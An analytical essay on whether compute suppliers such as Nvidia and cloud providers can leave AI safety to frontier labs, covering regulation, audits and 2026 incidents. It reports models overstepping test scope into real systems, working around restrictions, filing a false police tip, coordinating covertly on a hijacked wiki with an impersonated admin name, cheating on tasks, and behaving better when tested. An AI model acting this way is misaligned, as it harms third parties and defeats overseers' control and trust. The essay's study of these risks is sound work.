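Cloud providers are closer to a lab's work than Nvidia is, because the lab's programs run on their machines. Like Nvidia's, their rules are mostly against misuse. Amazon's acceptable use policy bans illegal activity, the promotion of violence and attacks on other people's networks. Oracle's standard cloud agreement forbids customers to injure people or damage property, and Google's cloud terms restrict uses in which a failure could kill someone, such as running a nuclear plant. Microsoft bans mass surveillance of civilians, and CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, forbids unlawful use. A lab that trains a very capable model for its own use doesn't obviously break any of these rules, but contracts with the biggest labs are private and may contain stricter terms.

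Cloud providers' checks on customers also resemble Nvidia's. A provider knows who pays the bill, screens for sanctioned parties, and under the November rule must know where a large customer's parent company is based. These checks still may not identify the lab developing the model. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 share prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue the year before. When Microsoft rents machines to serve someone else, CoreWeave's direct customer is a well-known company rather than the model's developer.

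In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that cloud providers can act as intermediaries between labs and governments, much as banks do when they report suspicious payments. They suggest providers could help secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. To bill customers, providers already collect some of the information they would need, including how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They could often tell training from other work without reading the customer's code or data. During training, thousands of chips exchange data at a steady, high rate, whereas the load from serving users rises and falls with demand.

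From its billing records a provider can estimate the size of a training run, which is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab rents 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second and on average achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations.

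The provider would have to guess the 40%, but even if the true figure were 30% or 50%, it would know the run was very large. It would not know what data the lab used, what the model could do, or whether the lab had tested it.

Providers don't see most of the rest because they have promised their customers privacy. Businesses would not put their records in a cloud whose staff could read them, so providers promise not to look, and some have designed their systems to prevent it. Amazon built the hardware underneath its current servers so that its own employees can't see what customers are processing, and some recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it. These protections are valuable, especially to a lab whose cloud provider also builds competing models. Labs also divide their work among providers. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had agreements with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave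 and Amazon, so a single provider might see only part of what OpenAI was doing.

| Party | Normally knows | Normally doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its direct buyer, and the location of some chips | What the chips compute |
| Cloud provider | The customer, number of chips, hours, network traffic and power use | Training data, code, and what the model can do |
| Lab | All of the above for its own work, plus its test results | Much about how its model will behave in new situations |

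Huang divided the OpenAI incident into a failure to contain the agents and a failure to align them. A cloud provider can probably see the first kind of failure better than the second. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's systems has to send traffic out of the data center, and an operator who is watching might notice. But an operator who can't see a model's outputs or test results can't tell that the model has learned to pursue its task by forbidden means. The claim that providers can see little is therefore weaker for escapes than for the flaws in a model that lead to them.

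### Nadella's advice about assurances

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a long post about how companies should handle the AI models they use, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella argued that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code but can't do this with a modern model. He therefore advised companies to treat any advanced model as a possible insider threat, limit what it can reach, keep tamper-proof records of what it does and make sure that an authorized person can always stop it. He wrote that a company using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the provider gives. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports the same advice and notes that it followed several incidents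 in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted in unintended ways.

Nadella was addressing companies that deploy models, not companies that rent computers to labs, so he did not contradict himself or Microsoft. But his reasoning is hard to limit to deployment. If a lab can't vouch for how a finished, tested model will behave, it surely can't vouch for a half-trained one, and Microsoft rents labs the computers they use for training. A cloud provider that relies on a lab's reputation is trusting much the same kind of assurance that Nadella told his customers not to accept.

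One difference between the two situations helps the cloud provider. A company that deploys a model decides what the model can access, so it can protect itself without the lab's cooperation, whereas a provider has much less say over how a lab arranges its tests. But the provider controls the network and the power supply, so it is one of the few outsiders that could stop a model in the middle of a task, as long as someone told it there was an emergency.

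### Two suppliers that limited a government

Technology companies have sometimes restricted customers whose legal standing was not in doubt. In May 2025, Microsoft said that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

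Microsoft did this without reading the unit's files. Smith said the reviewers had respected the customer's privacy and used only the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. These showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft's limited view of what customers do therefore didn't prevent it from investigating once it had a specific allegation and decided to look into it. But it had been a serious obstacle earlier, when the first review missed what journalists later found.

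Microsoft seems to have lost little business over the decision. It kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and other contracts with the military. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data center within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had far greater consequences. The lab had a defense contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to keep a company out of defense work. A November 2026 review of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two conflicting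 rulings. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Critics of arms makers ask suppliers to keep some control over their products after delivery, but the government treated that control as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Compute suppliers could reasonably fear the same treatment if they cut off a lab that the government depended on.

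These two cases show that a supplier can limit what a lawful buyer does, and they suggest when suppliers are likely to try. Microsoft acted against one unit of a foreign customer after a newspaper published the facts, while Anthropic asked its own government for limits in advance and suffered for it. Both suppliers objected to something the customer might do on purpose, rather than trying to prevent an accident, and neither was supplying compute to a lab.

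### When the supplier owns part of the lab

The legitimate-customer defense assumes that the seller and buyer are separate, but AI suppliers often own stakes in their customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. By then Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google also owned a stake in it. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. As part of the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, on machines that use Nvidia chips.

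A supplier's defense is weaker if it also owns a stake in the lab. An investor earns more if the lab's models succeed, so it has a reason to want the training to go ahead, which makes it look more like a participant in Kutz's sense. Amazon looks even more like one, because Anthropic's engineers have helped develop the chips that Amazon supplies to Anthropic. An investor also tends to learn more about a company than a supplier does and to have more influence over it, so it has less excuse for not knowing. Its opinion of the lab's character is also weaker evidence, because it has a financial reason to judge the lab favorably.

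A minority stake doesn't give a company control, however. Nvidia can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and a large investor may have no right to see a lab's safety tests. Owning part of a lab could make a supplier more careful, since a disaster would destroy the value of its shares. But the supplier would bear only a small part of the losses from a very large accident, while still receiving its full share of the profits if all went well.

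A supplier that trains its own AI models can't use the defense for them, because no separate customer is involved. Google can use it for compute it supplies to outside customers such as Anthropic, but not for compute used by Google DeepMind. The same applies to Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models.

Nvidia also publishes its own models, a family called Nemotron. Its sustainability report says that outside tools independently test high-risk models and that every model and dataset must go through an approval process before release. These procedures may or may not be good enough for the most powerful systems, but they show that Nvidia has staff who know what to ask about a model's safety. It would have trouble arguing that it isn't competent to ask the same questions about a customer's model.

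### The suppliers' best case

Nvidia and the cloud providers can still reasonably argue for leaving the judgment to others. Most of what they sell does no harm. Nvidia's sustainability report describes a drug company using more than 1,000 of its chips for medical research, and scientists in California using them to map coastal flooding. The same chips can train a frontier model, and a supplier can't tell from an individual chip how it will be used. To supervise every use, a supplier would have to spy on thousands of honest customers to learn something useful about a few.

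This is convincing for most customers but much less so for frontier labs. A supplier doesn't need to inspect files to learn what a company like Anthropic or OpenAI wants its chips for, because the labs announce it. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and their orders are so large that suppliers negotiate each one individually, often over many months. In *Direct Sales*, the morphine case, the quantity was evidence of what the buyer was doing. With frontier labs, suppliers already know the intended use. They don't know how safely the labs are going about it, but they could ask for that information.

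The argument about authority is harder to answer. Huang runs a company, and nobody elected him to decide which AI research may continue. Nvidia is so dominant that it could ruin a lab by cutting it off. Nvidia also invests in some labs and not others, so rivals would suspect that any such decision was about money. Cloud providers that build their own models would face even more suspicion if they demanded to see a competitor's safety tests. A lab might also respond by moving to a supplier that asks fewer questions, as the Israeli unit apparently planned to do.

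These are good reasons for suppliers not to act as regulators, but weaker reasons for them not to ask questions. A supplier can ask a lab for an independent audit without claiming any authority over its research, and Huang has already said that he supports such auditors. Nvidia also turned away more than half of its Asian customers over the risk of smuggling, and did not suggest that it lacked the authority to do so.

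## Are frontier AI labs lawful and well-governed customers?

Nvidia and the cloud providers leave most safety decisions to the labs that use their compute. That makes sense if the labs decide well, or if the law compels them to. The main American labs are lawful customers in that suppliers may sell to them, although the Pentagon has labeled one of them, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. How much their lawfulness shows about safety depends on what the law requires.

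### What the law requires of labs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The hypothetical 90-day run on 50,000 chips would exceed that threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

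New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most California cases. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules of this type, requiring labs to publish and implement safety frameworks.

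The EU AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce the "systemic" risks they find and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do this, and it can order a model off the market. However, the Act may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally.

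A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A supplier therefore can't tell from a model's release what officials tested or what worried them.

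*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities. Its biggest problem, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

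| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty on labs | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| June executive order | In force but voluntary | Give the government early access | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls |
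| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards | Yes |

### What obeying the law shows

A lab's compliance with the American rules now in force is weak evidence that it operates safely. Under SB 53 a lab writes its own framework, so compliance mainly shows that the lab does what it said it would do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and does not bind the company at all on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right,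 a supplier that asks whether Anthropic complies with its framework is holding it to the weaker of its two policies.

The penalties are also small. A violation of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million, while Calvin puts Anthropic's compute deals at $500 billion.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a lab whose model broke into another company's computers would probably have nothing to report under that provision. The break-in might not even be a crime, because American hacking law generally requires that a person intended to get in without permission. The SAFE AI Act would partly fill this gap by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

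Labs have also tried to shape the rules they will have to obey. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. But labs have also sought stronger rules. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, report that OpenAI has proposed amendments to strengthen it.

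Many outsiders think voluntary measures and transparency rules are not enough. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency will reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". These groups campaign for regulation, so their view of the labs is unsurprising, but they are right about the law. No American statute yet requires a lab to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

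### Going beyond the law

Some labs do much more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, and much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It also lists ways the company's assessment could be wrong. For example, the models might have more hidden abilities, or recognize that they are being tested more often, than the company believes.

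According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, Anthropic also used the report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and to lower its assessment of its earlier protection against known chemical and biological threats. The company disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

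Labs have also begun to accept outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. In a separate review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. A company that accepts such criticism and acts on it is better governed than one that keeps its reasoning private.

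Some of these measures have slowed the labs down or lost them money. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists other costly steps, such as delaying a model called Mythos, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive but suspects that in several cases Anthropic had to take them for other reasons.

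In December the White House announced dates for a voluntary accord that it had reached in September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is useful for judging suppliers because Nvidia signed it. From January, Nvidia will know that the other signatories should each have an auditor, and it could ask them what the auditors found.

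### METR's best guess

The most reassuring outside judgment of a lab is the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

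The researchers' reason matters more to a compute supplier than their conclusion, since if the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. Labs buy compute largely to make more capable models, so a supplier that cites METR's guess about the July models is using evidence about old models to justify helping to build more powerful ones.

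The models are also improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for models as of July 15, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

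METR had limited access and limited freedom to publish. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason for a safety-minded lab to have, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

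Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The criticism of METR's authority is convincing, because a reviewer can't stop a company that can shut it out, but the criticism of its judgment is weaker, since METR has bluntly criticized Anthropic in public.

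Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble knowing what to measure. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An explosives inspector can check a storage site against an accepted standard, but an AI auditor has no comparable standard yet. An audit can therefore currently establish little for a supplier that relies on it.

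### Incidents in 2026

Labs have given outsiders a good deal of evidence about their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After finding a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely. It found no other cases as severe, and it notified everyone affected.

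Few arms makers could describe an investigation as thorough as that one. But Anthropic found the fourth incident, which happened in January, only after it came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material to show METR. Anthropic also made the events sound milder than they were. Calvin's list includes a letter in which it told Congress that the events were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back.

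A second case is harder to blame on a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. For these tests, Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it applies to general-release models, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary customers' use. It is more relevant to labs and test centers, where models often run without those safeguards.

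In October Anthropic disclosed a wider set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Police marked the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

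OpenAI has had similar trouble. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. One of them copied an administrator's username, replacing a Latin letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about the case for many months before it became public.

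None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that a well-known, lawful lab can lose track of what its models are doing during routine work and take months to find out. A supplier that waited for the lab to report the problem would have learned of it even later.

### Commitments and dissent

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if it could not show the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A serious argument for it is that a careful lab that stops alone may just let less careful ones take the lead. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry.

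The change still weakens the suppliers' case. A firm promise to stop would have given a supplier a good reason to leave the decision to Anthropic. Without one, the supplier is trusting the company's judgment at the point when Anthropic would lose the most by stopping. Amodei's argument also explains why a lab might continue despite serious doubts about safety, which is the situation a supplier should worry about.

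OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October raises the separate question of whether bad news can get out of a lab. OpenAI said an internal investigation found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "significant breach of trust". The researchers dispute that and, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

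Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A lab has good reasons to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and it could have had that effect even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. A supplier that relies on auditors to learn of dangers needs lab employees who are willing to talk to those auditors.

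On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pause commitments. The Next Web reported that the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement is important evidence of Anthropic's reputation, which is part of its standing. It is weaker evidence of the company's conduct, since most of the signatories had no inside knowledge. Some were also accelerationists, who want faster AI development and presumably object to Anthropic for different reasons than safety researchers do.

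### How much labs differ

Some frontier labs are more careful than others, and the security startup Gray Swan has tried to measure one difference between their products. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
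| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A supplier that treats every well-known lab as equally trustworthy ignores these differences, which are too large to dismiss. But the rates describe individual models, and a lab can have both good and bad ones. One of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other.

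The rates also leave out most of what a compute supplier would need to know. They don't show how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved, how well its developer contains it during tests, or what an unreleased model is like halfway through training. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that a lab is open about incidents. OpenAI had the lowest rate, even though it seems to have kept the wiki incident quiet for months. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and labs that know they are being ranked have a reason to train specifically for the ranking.

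### The labs' own warnings

A supplier may not need to investigate a lab to learn that the lab's work could be dangerous, because people at the labs have said so. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This appears to be the letter Klein raised with Huang in September, after more people had signed it.

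Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 9 over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

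Amodei called for a slowdown the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, all backed the call. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

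Whether these warnings amount to notice depends on how specific they are. The gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* won partly because they knew only that some unnamed dealers were breaking the law. Amodei and Hubinger likewise spoke mostly about the technology as a whole, and neither said a particular training run would cause a disaster. But a gun maker supplies many dealers through its distributors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The heads of four of those companies have now called for a slower pace. The warnings also identify the dangerous activity: using AI to help train ever more capable models. Suppliers know which of their customers are doing that, and roughly how much compute they use.

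These warnings are about danger from ordinary use, which a lab's good standing does little to make safer. A supplier can fairly cite Anthropic's reputation as evidence that the company will not build a weapon on purpose, but not as a reason to dismiss the fears of Anthropic's own staff about accidents.

Dismissing the warnings would also weaken the supplier's defense, because a buyer's reputation is useful to a seller mainly as a reason to believe the buyer. If Amodei and his colleagues are honest and competent, the supplier should take their warnings seriously, and if they aren't, their company's reputation is a much weaker defense. The supplier could reply that they are honest but mistaken. It may be right, but it would need its own reasons for thinking so and would no longer be relying on the customer's reputation.

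### Disputed warnings and candor

Many people think the warnings are mistaken or self-serving. Huang regards them as a distraction, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favor the leading companies. Moody objects to describing agents as "rogue" because doing so treats software as if it were human and hides other important issues. Anthropic formally assessed the catastrophic risk from its own models as "low", and METR's best guess was the same.

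These are good reasons to discount a figure like Hubinger's, which is a personal judgment rather than a measurement. But a supplier would have to discount it very heavily before the danger became negligible. Suppose it thinks 10% is ten times too high, which leaves 1% over the decade, and attributes a fifth of that to one lab. That lab would then have a 0.2% chance, or 1 in 500, of causing the death of everyone on Earth. A company selling explosives to a mine would surely want to know more if a similar calculation gave a 1 in 500 chance that the explosives would destroy the nearest town. The lack of settled methods that Cotra points out also makes confident reassurance as hard to justify as confident alarm.

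The suspicion of self-interest is stronger for some people than for others. Amodei might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, and talk of enormous power can help sell a product. Employees who asked for slower development have less to gain, because many own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind. Huang and other suppliers have the opposite interest, since slower development would probably reduce their sales.

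The other reply is that candor is a sign of good governance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists Anthropic's admissions, including that it trained on misaligned behavior during a production run and let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Anthropic did not have to reveal all of this. If suppliers refused to sell to labs over every such admission, labs would learn to admit less, and everyone would know less about the danger.

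This is a good argument for preferring a candid lab to a secretive one. A hospital that publishes its surgical errors may well be safer than one that claims to have none, and a supplier would be foolish to drop it for being honest. But published errors are still errors, and when a lab discloses its own, its supplier can be expected to know more about them.

A supplier is also no less informed about the risks when the lab it serves says nothing about them. Frontier labs use similar methods on similar hardware, so Anthropic's warnings about training very capable models also apply to a competitor that trains them without issuing warnings. That competitor's cloud provider can read Anthropic's risk report as easily as Anthropic's own suppliers can.
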